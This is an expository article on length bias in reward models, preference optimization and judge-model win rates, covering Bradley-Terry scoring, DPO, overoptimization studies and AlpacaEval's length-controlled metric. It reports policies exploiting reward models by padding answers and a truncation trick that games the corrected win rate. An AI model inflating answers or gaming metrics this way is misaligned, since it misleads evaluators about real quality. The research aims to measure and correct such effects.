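# Correcting length bias in reward models, preference optimization and win rates

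## How preferences become rewards, and rewards become model behavior

Length bias is a change in an answer's score caused by its length rather than its content or correctness. It affects the automatic scorers that AI developers rely on, such as reward models and judge models. Developers train a reward model on human or AI preferences to give an answer a numerical score. A judge model is a language model that they ask which of two answers is better. When a scorer favors long answers, language models trained with it grow wordier, and a ranking that uses it can put a long wrong answer above a short right one. Simply taking points off for length is a poor fix because a complete answer often needs to be long. Researchers have tried corrections in the reward model's training, its finished scores, the objective that trains the language model, and the win rates that compare models afterwards.

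Nearly all of these corrections change some part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's scores (Lambert's 2025 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

### From preference pairs to scores

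The training data consists of preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, with one labeled as preferred (the winner) and the other as rejected (the loser). The label need not come from a careful reader. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses datasets that choose the winner in different ways. In one, human annotators compared long answers to open questions. In another, the winner was the answer with more upvotes on a technical question site. In a third, a language model wrote both answers, and the loser came from a prompt that told the model to be unhelpful.

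A pair records which answer won. It does not record why, or by how much. To get from such records to a score, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 to

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose answer 1 scores 2.0 and answer 2 scores 1.0. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so answer 1 should win 73% of comparisons. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, since only the difference enters the formula. A score of 2.0 is therefore neither good nor bad until there is another answer to the same prompt to set beside it.

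To build the reward model, developers take an existing language model and attach a small output layer that produces one number for a prompt and an answer. They then adjust its weights to minimize, over all the pairs,

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}}).$$

This loss is 0.31 when the winner scores 1 point higher than the loser and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. The expression has no term for accuracy or helpfulness, so the reward model can lower the loss by using any feature of the text that tends to separate winners from losers. If the winners in a dataset are longer on average, giving longer responses higher scores will reduce the loss.

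### From scores to behavior

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, written π(y | x): a probability for every possible answer y to a prompt x. The standard objective is

$$\text{expected reward} \;-\; \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model, usually the language model as it stood before this stage of training. To compute it, one averages log(π / π_ref) over answers sampled from the current policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves probability onto answers that the reference model rarely gives. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it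 was fitted to, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact optimum. The best policy reweights the reference model by the exponential of the reward,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. A made-up case shows how strongly β matters. Say a prompt has only two possible answers, a short one that the reference model gives 80% of the time and a long one that it gives 20% of the time, and the reward model scores the long one higher by 1. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the long answer about 40% of the time. With β = 0.5 it is 65%, and with β = 0.1 it is more than 99.9%. If that one-point lead came from length bias and the two answers were equally good, the policy would move all the same. A mild lean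 in the score can become a nearly fixed habit in the model.

Real models have too many possible answers for anyone to compute the optimum directly, so developers approach it by sampling. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples answers and trains a separate "value" model to predict their reward. It raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than predicted, lowers the probability of the others, and clips each update so that the policy changes only a little at a time. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model and compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question.

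PPO implementations usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward token by token, whereas GRPO adds it directly to the training loss. Some recent work omits the penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does so for mathematical reasoning with tools, but its reward comes from a rule-based checker. Learned reward models are easier to fool, so this is weak evidence that omitting the penalty is safe with them.

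Best-of-N uses the same scores without any training. The developer samples N answers from the model, scores each, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The model's weights don't change, but the distribution of chosen answers differs from the model's ordinary output by a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Best-of-N is convenient for experiments because researchers can optimize harder against a reward model just by raising N, and any length bias in the scores will appear in the chosen answers.

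### Log-probabilities and DPO

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and everything written so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these, and its logarithm is therefore a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{k} \log \pi(y_k \mid y_{<k}, x).$$

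An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. No probability exceeds 1, so no term in the sum is above zero, and each additional token either lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. If every token has probability 0.5, a 20-token answer has a log-probability of about −14 and a 200-token answer has one of about −139, although no single token is less likely. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* that the probability of a whole answer shrinks exponentially with its length, and answers often run to hundreds of tokens. Comparing the raw probabilities of a short answer and a long one therefore mostly compares their lengths.

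Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model and without sampling. Its derivation starts from the optimal policy above. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} = \log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Z(x) is hopeless to compute, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. The probability that the winner beats the loser becomes an expression in the optimal policy and the reference model alone. DPO puts the model in training, π_θ, in the place of the unknown optimum and minimizes the same kind of loss as before:

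$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big),$$

averaged over the preference pairs, with y_w for the winner, y_l for the loser, and π(y) as shorthand for π(y | x). The quantity β log(π_θ / π_ref) stands exactly where the reward model's score used to stand. It is the implicit reward: the score that the model's own probabilities assign to an answer, relative to the reference model. With β = 0.1, if training has raised the winner's log-probability by 4 and lowered the loser's by 6, their implicit rewards are 0.4 and −0.6. The gap is 1, and the implied chance that the winner wins is once again 73%.

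The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Lambert notes that, in practice, DPO often lowers the probability of both, and the rejected answer's by more. He also reports that reinforcement learning tends to slightly outperform DPO in direct comparisons, but that developers use DPO widely because it is much simpler. Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 are among the models trained with it.

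An answer's implicit reward is a sum over tokens because its log-probability is. Dividing by the reference model's probability removes the automatic fall in log-probability with length, and at the start of training, when the two models are identical, every answer has an implicit reward of zero regardless of length. But the changes that training makes add up over tokens. If training raises the log-probability of each token by 0.02 on average, then at β = 0.1 a 100-token answer has an implicit reward of 0.2 and a 300-token answer has one of 0.6. A uniform fall per token would likewise lower the longer answer's reward more. Length normalization, which divides the total by the number of tokens, is meant to remove this effect.

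### Why optimization finds the flaws in a score

A reward model's score is an estimate, so some answers score too high and others too low. In a random sample of answers, these errors would roughly cancel. Optimization selects answers with high scores, and an answer can score high because it is good or because the error is in its favor, so the selected answers contain more favorable errors than a random sample would. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work this out for a simple case in which the score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. The share of the apparent gain that is real is then the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variance of the noise is a third of the variance of quality, three quarters of the gain is real.

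In that simple case true quality still rises, only more slowly than the score. For the experiments in the same paper, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers, because human labels are expensive. They used it to label 100,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models on most of them, and optimized against the small models with both PPO and best-of-N. The small models' scores kept climbing, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues present this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and they conclude from the fall that simple independent noise can't be the only cause.

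In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", the KL penalty acted like stopping the training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the true score was no better with the penalty than without it. The paper warns that this result may depend heavily on its training settings.

How far a model can safely be optimized against a reward model also depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter stand-in for the human and up to 300,000 comparisons. In both its theory and its measurements, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the allowed KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Past the point where the two are about equal, more optimization mostly risks making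 the result worse, and more data helps little. By the formula alone, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by about a tenth. The evidence for the flattening is stronger than for the exact curve, since a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward model. The study also reweighted or selected samples from a fixed model instead of training a new one, and it used no human labels.

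DPO has no separate reward model, but it is still prone to over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-type methods well, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true score. In the same experiments, smaller models and models held closer to the reference model relied more on simple features such as length.

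Length bias is easy to exploit because a model can lengthen its answer to almost any prompt without knowing more about the subject. Preferred answers in the training data also tend to be a little longer, so the reward model has already learned to reward length. When Singhal and colleagues ran PPO with a reward based only on closeness to a target length, they got most of the improvement that learned reward models had produced, according to simulated judges that may have had a length bias of their own.

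## When length is a bias and when it is a sign of quality

A reward model that gives long answers high scores may be biased, or the long answers may be better. We can't tell which from the scores alone. A correction should remove the bias but keep the credit for quality, so it needs a definition that separates the two.

### What counts as length bias

Length bias is the effect of length with content and correctness held fixed, so finding it means comparing two versions of one answer that differ in length and in nothing else. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, write this kind of comparison as an average treatment effect, a quantity from causal statistics. For length it is

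$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y_{\text{long}}) - R(x, y_{\text{short}})\big],$$

where R is the reward model's score, x is a prompt, and the two y's are versions of the same answer with the same facts, tone and style. The average runs over many prompts. If the result is above zero, the reward model adds points for length as such. If it is below zero, the reward model takes points off, which is also a length bias, and some recent reward models have it.

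A much easier calculation is to sort a set of answers into long and short and subtract one average score from the other:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{long}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{short}].$$

This is a correlation between length and reward, so it mixes the effect of length with that of everything that tends to come with length in that set. The difference can be large even if length itself has no effect on the reward.

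The two calculations can give very different results. Suppose a reward model's score equals an answer's true quality plus 0.6 points for every 100 tokens, and five answers to one question score as follows.

| Answer | Description | Tokens | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct, short | 100 | 1 | 1.6 |
| B | A with padding added | 300 | 1 | 2.8 |
| C | wrong, long | 300 | 0 | 1.8 |
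| D | wrong, short | 100 | 0 | 0.6 |
| E | correct and more complete | 300 | 2 | 3.8 |

The length bias is the 1.2-point gap between A and B, which comes from 200 tokens of padding. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap gives B a 77% chance of beating A, although the two are equally good and the chance should be 50%. The bias also puts C, a long wrong answer, above A, a short correct one, because the bonus for 200 extra tokens is bigger than the one point of quality between them. If the bonus were below 0.5 points per 100 tokens, A would beat C, but B would still outscore A because of its padding.

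The three long answers have an average score of 2.8 and the two short ones 1.1, a difference of 1.7. Only 1.2 of that is length bias. The other 0.5 comes from quality, which averages 1 point in the long answers, because of E, and 0.5 in the short ones. A developer who removed the whole 1.7 would also remove the half point that the long answers earned through quality. Making the score uncorrelated with length is the right goal only if length and quality are unrelated in the answers being scored.

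Length and quality may well be related. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a correction for length bias but leaves open whether human preferences correlate with length. People tend to rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one, and the thorough one is usually longer.

Verbosity is a property of the answer, while length bias is a property of the scorer. An answer is verbose if some of its length adds no useful content. B and E both have 300 tokens, but only B is verbose. An unbiased scorer may still receive verbose answers, but it would score B no higher than A. A biased scorer adds 1.8 points to both B and E, even though E has no padding.

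### Three hard cases

A padded answer is the easy case for the definition. Removing the padding from B loses nothing useful, so comparing B with A holds content fixed, and any advantage B gains over A is bias.

A mathematical proof needs its steps, so a 40-line proof cut down to its first and last lines no longer proves anything. The full proof deserves a higher score than the cut version, because cutting removed content as well as length. Some of the gap could still be length bias, though. The full proof might gain 1 point for its steps and another 1.2 for its length, and comparing it with the cut version would show only the total of 2.2. Measuring the length bias separately would require padding a complete proof and checking whether its score rises.

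When a user asks for one line, length is part of what makes an answer correct, so stretching the answer to 300 tokens makes it worse, and a lower score is accurate. If the reward model scores the long answer higher, the cause is probably a general bonus for length that outweighs the broken instruction. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* points out that users also sometimes ask explicitly for longer and more detailed answers, in which case a short answer is worse.

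So 200 extra tokens can make no difference to a response's quality, improve it a lot, or make it worse, depending on the prompt and on what the tokens contain. A rule based only on token count cannot distinguish these cases.

### Measuring it without perfect pairs

Pairs of answers that differ only in length are rare, so researchers have to make them. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite each answer, changing only one attribute, but it also made other changes, such as correcting typos. They therefore had it rewrite the new version to restore the original attribute, and compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Because GPT-4o rewrote both, the accidental improvements should cancel out.

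They tested this where they knew the right answer. In one test they added typos only to movie reviews that began with a vowel, which shouldn't affect a reward model's score. The simple comparison of averages and the single rewrite both showed an effect of the starting vowel, which grew with the number of typos. The double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero. In another test they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, since length should have no effect on whether a review is positive, and selected reviews so that the long ones were mostly positive. The comparison of averages again showed a growing "effect" of length, while the double rewrite did not.

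On several leading reward models of the time, comparing averages gave much larger effects of length than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias in reward models may be mainly an artifact of how people had measured it. They also looked at a reward model whose developers had tried to reduce several biases of an earlier one, including length bias. Its improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the change may have lowered scores for complex answers as a side effect.

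That conclusion is probably too strong. The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same accidental changes in both directions. This is plausible for typos, which the rewriter fixes whatever the instruction. It is much less plausible for length, because a rewriter told to lengthen an answer tends to add information, and one told to shorten it has to drop some. The content then changes along with the length, and the second rewrite doesn't cancel that change. If the rewriter changes the length only slightly, the measured effect will also be slight. The experiments are good evidence that raw averages exaggerate length bias, but they don't isolate how much padding raises the score.

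*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judge models that compare answers about images, uses a different definition that needs no rewriting. It takes pairs in which the better answer is known and computes

$$\text{LB} = \text{accuracy when the better answer is longer} - \text{accuracy when it is shorter}.$$

A judge that always picked the longer answer would have an LB of 1, and one unaffected by length should have an LB of about 0. Among the five answers above, four pairs differ in both length and quality. The biased score ranks A against E, B against D, and D against E correctly, and in each the better answer is longer. It ranks A against C incorrectly, where the better answer is shorter, so LB is 1, the maximum. If the bonus were 0.4 points per 100 tokens instead of 0.6, A would score 1.4 and C 1.2, all four verdicts would be right, and LB would be 0, even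 though padding A into B would still earn 0.8 points. LB detects a bias only when it is strong enough to flip verdicts. It can also be nonzero without any bias if the pairs with a short correct answer happen to be harder. Its advantage is that anyone with a labeled dataset can compute it.

### The evidence from 2023

The first detailed studies of length in RLHF mostly measured correlations. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, scored 4,000 answers from a language model with it, and found that the scores rose strongly with length. They describe length as a confounder that correlates with the features people care about, perhaps partly because annotators lean toward longer answers, and that the reward model uses as a shortcut.

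Singhal and colleagues first tested the length heuristic, which always picks the longer answer, on WebGPT (human judgments), Stack (upvotes) and RLCD (answers from helpful and unhelpful prompts). It matched the recorded preference in 55.7% of pairs on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures don't measure bias, since they surely include pairs in which the longer answer won because it was better.

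The reward models' scores correlated with length far more strongly than the labels did. Singhal and colleagues generated eight answers to each prompt and computed the correlation between score and length among them. It averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. WebGPT's labels favored longer answers the least, but its reward model had the strongest correlation with length. That reward model was also the least accurate at predicting preferences, at 61.5% compared with 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD. Its accuracy was only about 6 points higher than the length heuristic's.

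Singhal and colleagues' explanation is that reward models learn length when they can't learn much else. They trained a reward model for five passes through the data and tracked how much higher the preferred answer in each pair scored than the rejected one. The difference stayed near zero for most pairs, so the model never learned to separate them. The pairs it confidently got right were "easy" ones in which the longer answer was preferred. When it was confidently wrong, the rejected answer was nearly always the longer one. They suspect that this small group of easy examples dominates training, which would explain why balancing the lengths in the data didn't always remove the link between length and reward.

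Reward doesn't always increase with length, though. A reward model trained on preferences for harmless answers gave scores that had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. Short refusals are often harmless, so brevity was an easy feature for the model to learn.

Singhal and colleagues then measured how much of the gain from PPO came from length. They sorted answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and calculated how much the average score rose within each bucket. A rise within a bucket can't come from longer answers, since all the answers in it have about the same length. They divided the average rise within buckets by the total rise to estimate the share of the gain that didn't come from length.

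| Dataset | Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | Total rise in reward | Rise within buckets | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The 2% on WebGPT needs caution because the answers before and after training barely overlapped in length, so few buckets held enough of both for a fair comparison. A stronger KL penalty kept the answers shorter and produced more overlap, and the share rose to 15%. The 53% on Stack is probably too favorable, because the answers there were already close to the length limit before training and had little room to grow.

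A deeper problem with the method is that it attributes everything that comes with a longer answer to length. Suppose training moves a language model from answer A to answer E, and the score rises by 2.2, of which 1 point is real quality. Because A and E are in different buckets, the analysis would attribute the whole rise to length, as if the model had moved from A to the padded B. The stratified figures are therefore an upper limit on the damage, and they don't measure how much of the extra text was padding.

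The third experiment was the PPO run that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Its reward was

$$1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where L is the target, from 120 tokens on RLCD to 250 on Stack. Simulated judges then compared the trained models with the model before PPO, so that 50% would mean no improvement. On WebGPT, the length-only reward won 56% of comparisons and the learned reward model 58%. On RLCD it was 64% against 63%, and on Stack 59% against 58%.

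Two control runs suggest that the judges weren't simply counting words. In one, Singhal and colleagues took eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these answers were longer than those from length-only training (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time. On RLCD they won 52%. In the other, they ran length-only training without the KL penalty. Answers on those two datasets became much longer still, and win rates fell to 53% and 51%. The researchers guess that the KL penalty rules out repetitive filler, so the language model has to lengthen its answers by describing things more fully. If so, the reward for length was producing some answers like E along with answers like B, which would make length a real, if crude, sign of quality in this setting. But the simulated judges may share the length bias, so we can't tell from this experiment how much better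 the answers were.

### Padding answers and cutting them short

A test that distinguishes padding from completeness has to vary them separately. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) does this for five judge models. It starts with 50 short answers, averaging about 64 words, and uses a language model to expand them to an average of 178 words with elaboration but no new facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer answer minus the share in which it picked the shorter, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

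For the other half of the test, he took 25 thorough answers of about 485 words and cut each one at a sentence boundary to roughly 40% of its length. Here the longer answer is better, and the figure is the share of pairs in which the judge picked it. This comparison is closer to E against A.

| Judge model | Expansion, plain prompt | Expansion, detailed prompt | Truncation, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
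| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

With a plain prompt, Llama and both Gemini models favored the padded answers, GPT-4o had almost no preference, and Claude slightly favored the shorter ones. All five nearly always chose the complete answer over the truncated one. Soumik interprets this as evidence that some judges favor length regardless of content while others respond to quality.

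The split is less reliable than it looks. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six verdicts in 50 pairs. The split also depends on the prompt. The detailed prompt in the table asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, including completeness, and each comparison was run twice with the answers in swapped order. Under that prompt, Claude and GPT-4o both favored the longer answers. The detailed prompt also raised Claude's agreement with human choices on MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, from 58% to 69.5%. Apparently a judge can agree more with human choices while becoming more easily swayed by padding.

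In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, so the direction of each comparison is correct, but in those 16 pairs the longer answer wasn't the padded one. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the padding, and people may pad differently. The experiments ran between April and June 2025, so the judges are no longer current models.

Even a perfect version of this test has limits. A positive expansion score is direct evidence of length bias, provided the padding is useless. Elaboration without new facts can still help a reader who needs the idea explained twice, so a judge that rewards it isn't obviously wrong. The truncation test can't detect a preference for length, because a judge that only counted words would get every pair right. It can detect the opposite fault, an excessive penalty on length. If a correction made the reward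 model subtract 0.6 points per 100 tokens instead of adding them, E would score 0.2 and A 0.4, and the reward model would choose the incomplete answer. An audit set for a correction therefore needs both kinds of pair.

Neither half compares C with A, a long wrong answer with a short correct one. A judge might favor padding when two answers are equally good but never let it outweigh an error. Measuring how much error extra length can make up for requires pairs with known errors and a range of lengths.

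Studies that observe judges without changing the answers find larger associations, but these are harder to interpret. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examined judge models that ranked and scored medical answers. It compared answers to the same question under the same judge, adjusting for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared. In one dataset, an answer twice as long placed 1.31 ranks higher. In multi-turn conversations from another dataset, doubling the length was associated with a gain of 1.66 to 3 ranks. A longer medical answer may well include a risk that a shorter one omits, so these figures could reflect bias, completeness or both.

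### Do human raters share the bias?

If human raters favor long answers as such, the bias is already in the labels, and a reward model that learned human preferences perfectly would have it too. The best recent evidence on whether they do comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 practicing attorneys judged answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three intended levels of quality, following instructions that asked for more or less analytical depth, completeness, precision and so on. The answers meant to be better were nearly always longer, so picking the longer one would have matched the intended ranking in 99.3% of pairs. The attorneys matched it in 66.9%.

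To see how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the attorneys for 300 further judgments. They kept each excellent answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one by the same amount it had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new weaker answer would have about 3,000. The attorneys had chosen the excellent answer 70.3% of the time in the original pairs, but chose it 43.7% of the time when the lengths were reversed.

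A simple model can estimate how much of the excellent answer's lead was associated with length. It assumes that being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the two answers' other differences stay the same. The excellent answer's lead over 50% is then the effect of quality plus the effect of length before the change (20.3 points), and quality minus length after it (−6.3 points). Solving gives about 7 points for quality and 13.3 for length, so roughly two thirds of the original lead was associated with length.

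Yang and colleagues say that this is not necessarily a bias. A language model that has to write 3,000 words instead of 1,000 may cover more issues, cite more clauses and consider more exceptions, and a lawyer could reasonably value that. The experiment reversed the lengths but didn't hold content fixed, so the 13.3 points mix B and E. Expanding the weaker answer with only filler would separate them.

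The attorneys also didn't reward length at a fixed number of points per 100 tokens, which is what the five-answer example assumes. In the original pairs, the excellent or better answer won 64.0% of the time when the gap in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest, with slightly higher figures in between. The attorneys may have reacted to which answer was longer rather than how much longer it was. Their median time per comparison was under two minutes, although the answers often differed by hundreds of words, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts such as favoring the longer answer may partly explain that speed.

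If people do favor longer answers, then studies that take human choices as the standard can only show how much more a judge model favors them. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long-form answers, found 419 cases in which GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice. In 248 of them (59%), GPT-4o picked a long answer where people had picked a concise one. *DeepRepoQA* (2026), on questions about software code, found that judge models' scores rose relative to human scores as answers got longer. The correlation was only 0.18, so length explained about 3% of the variation in the gap between judge and human scores. Both results suggest that judge models favor length modestly more than human raters do.

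## Length-controlled win rates

The best-known correction for length bias in rankings comes from AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark of 805 instructions of the kind people give a chatbot. A judge model compares the tested model's answer to each instruction with a fixed baseline model's answer. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Preview from November 2023 is both the baseline and the judge.

The raw win rate is the percentage of instructions on which the judge prefers the tested model's answer to the baseline's. The baseline's win rate is 50% by definition. To test how much length affects the win rate, AlpacaEval's developers prompted GPT-4 Preview to be concise in one run and to give as much detail as possible in another. The concise answers won 22.9% of comparisons and the detailed ones 64.3%. This 41-point difference is larger than the 33-point gap between GPT-4 Preview and Claude 2 on the leaderboard.

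The developers published a length-controlled win rate in 2024 and revised the paper in 2025. The metric is meant to estimate which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long.

### How the correction works

The first step is to fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts. It extends the Bradley-Terry model with a term for length and a term for the instruction. For a tested model m, a baseline b and an instruction x,

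$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big((\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

- The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is how much better the judge finds m than b once the regression has accounted for everything else.
- In the length term, Δ_x is the length of m's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of those differences over all the instructions. The tanh function squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1, so extra text matters most when the answers are similar in length and hardly at all when one is already much longer. The coefficient φ says how strongly length moves the verdict, and each tested model gets its own.
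- In the instruction term, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction and ψ is how much each model's chances depend on difficulty.

The second step is to set the length term to zero, keep the other two, calculate the predicted probability for every instruction and average the results.

For example, a model might have a model term of −0.4 and a length coefficient of 0.8, on an instruction whose instruction term is zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. The sum is 0.21, so the judge picks the model with probability σ(0.21), or about 55%. Without the length term, the probability is σ(−0.4), or about 40%, which puts the model clearly behind the baseline instead of slightly ahead. If its answers were two standard deviations longer, the raw rate would be 59%. Even longer answers could not raise it past 60%,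 because tanh never exceeds 1.

The length-controlled win rate is a regression estimate of a comparison that was never run, since no answers are shortened or rewritten. As with an ordinary win rate, the baseline scores 50% against itself, and if one model scores 40% against another, the second scores 60% against the first.

On AlpacaEval, the correction largely worked as intended. It narrowed the gap between GPT-4 Preview's concise and detailed answers from 41 points to about 10, with controlled win rates of 41.9% and 51.6%. On the March 2024 leaderboard, Claude 2, with an average answer length of 1,069, rose from 17.2% to 28.2% and gained nine places. A fine-tuned Mistral model with an average length of 2,521 fell from 33.2% to 29.7% and lost eight places, which reduced the gap between the two models from 16 points to 1.5.

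The developers also compared the ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors give a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Controlling the win rate for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test, which recomputes the result on many random resamples of the data, gave p = 0.07 for this rise, slightly above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

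### Truncated answers and two simpler corrections

A developer who knows the formula can try to exploit it by keeping the answers that are clearly better than the baseline's and about as long, and cutting all the others to a few characters. The cut answers lose and are very short, so the regression attributes their losses to length. Its estimate for answers of normal length then depends on the few good ones. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are cut and all lose, and 7 of the remaining 10 win. The raw win rate is 7%, but a regression with an unconstrained length coefficient would predict a win rate near 70% at equal length.

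AlpacaEval's developers tried this on GPT-4 outputs. The doctored answers had a raw win rate of 3.7% and a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. The developers then added regularization, a penalty on large values of φ, which limits how much of a model's losses the regression can attribute to length. The length-controlled rate fell to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate, and the scores of models with unaltered outputs hardly changed.

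Other people had already suggested simpler corrections. A length-balanced win rate averages the model's win rate on instructions where its answer was longer than the baseline's with its win rate where the answer was shorter. It needs enough answers of both kinds, because if a model's answers are longer on 780 of the 805 instructions, the other 25 determine half of its score. A length-normalized win rate divides the raw rate by a logistic function of the average difference in length. This is easy to compute, but the result is no longer a win rate, because two models' scores against each other may not add up to 100%.

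| Metric | Points gained by truncation | Variation across concise, standard and detailed prompts | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |

The length-balanced rate performs poorly, and the length-controlled rate is the hardest to change with a verbosity prompt. The correlations are weaker evidence for choosing among the corrected metrics. If the increase from 0.94 to 0.98 could be due to chance, so could the smaller differences between the corrections. The models on this leaderboard also had raw win rates from about 2% to 50%, a range wide enough that any sensible metric would rank most of them roughly correctly.

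### Comparing answers "as if" they were equally long

The developers describe the controlled rate as an estimate of a direct effect, a term from causal statistics. The identity of the model can affect the verdict through the length of its answers or in other ways, and the controlled rate is supposed to keep only the other effects. This works if length adds nothing of value. But a longer answer may win because it says more, and the regression then attributes that win to length. If a model's long answers tend to be like answer E in the earlier five-answer example, they win more often than its short ones, φ is large, and setting the length term to zero removes the reward for completeness along with the reward for padding.

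The formula can also correct too little for length. If a model's answers were always longer than the baseline's by nearly the same amount, the length term would be almost constant, and the regression could not separate it from the model term. Because the penalty falls on φ, the regression would attribute most of the effect to the model. A model that pads every answer evenly could therefore keep more of its advantage than one that pads only some answers.

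An answer's length is of some use to the judge, but how much is disputed. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose splitting an answer's quality into two parts. Desirability covers correctness, consistency, lack of toxicity and other properties that don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure with conditional entropy and which grows with word count. They hypothesize that a judge's view of quality is roughly the sum of the two.

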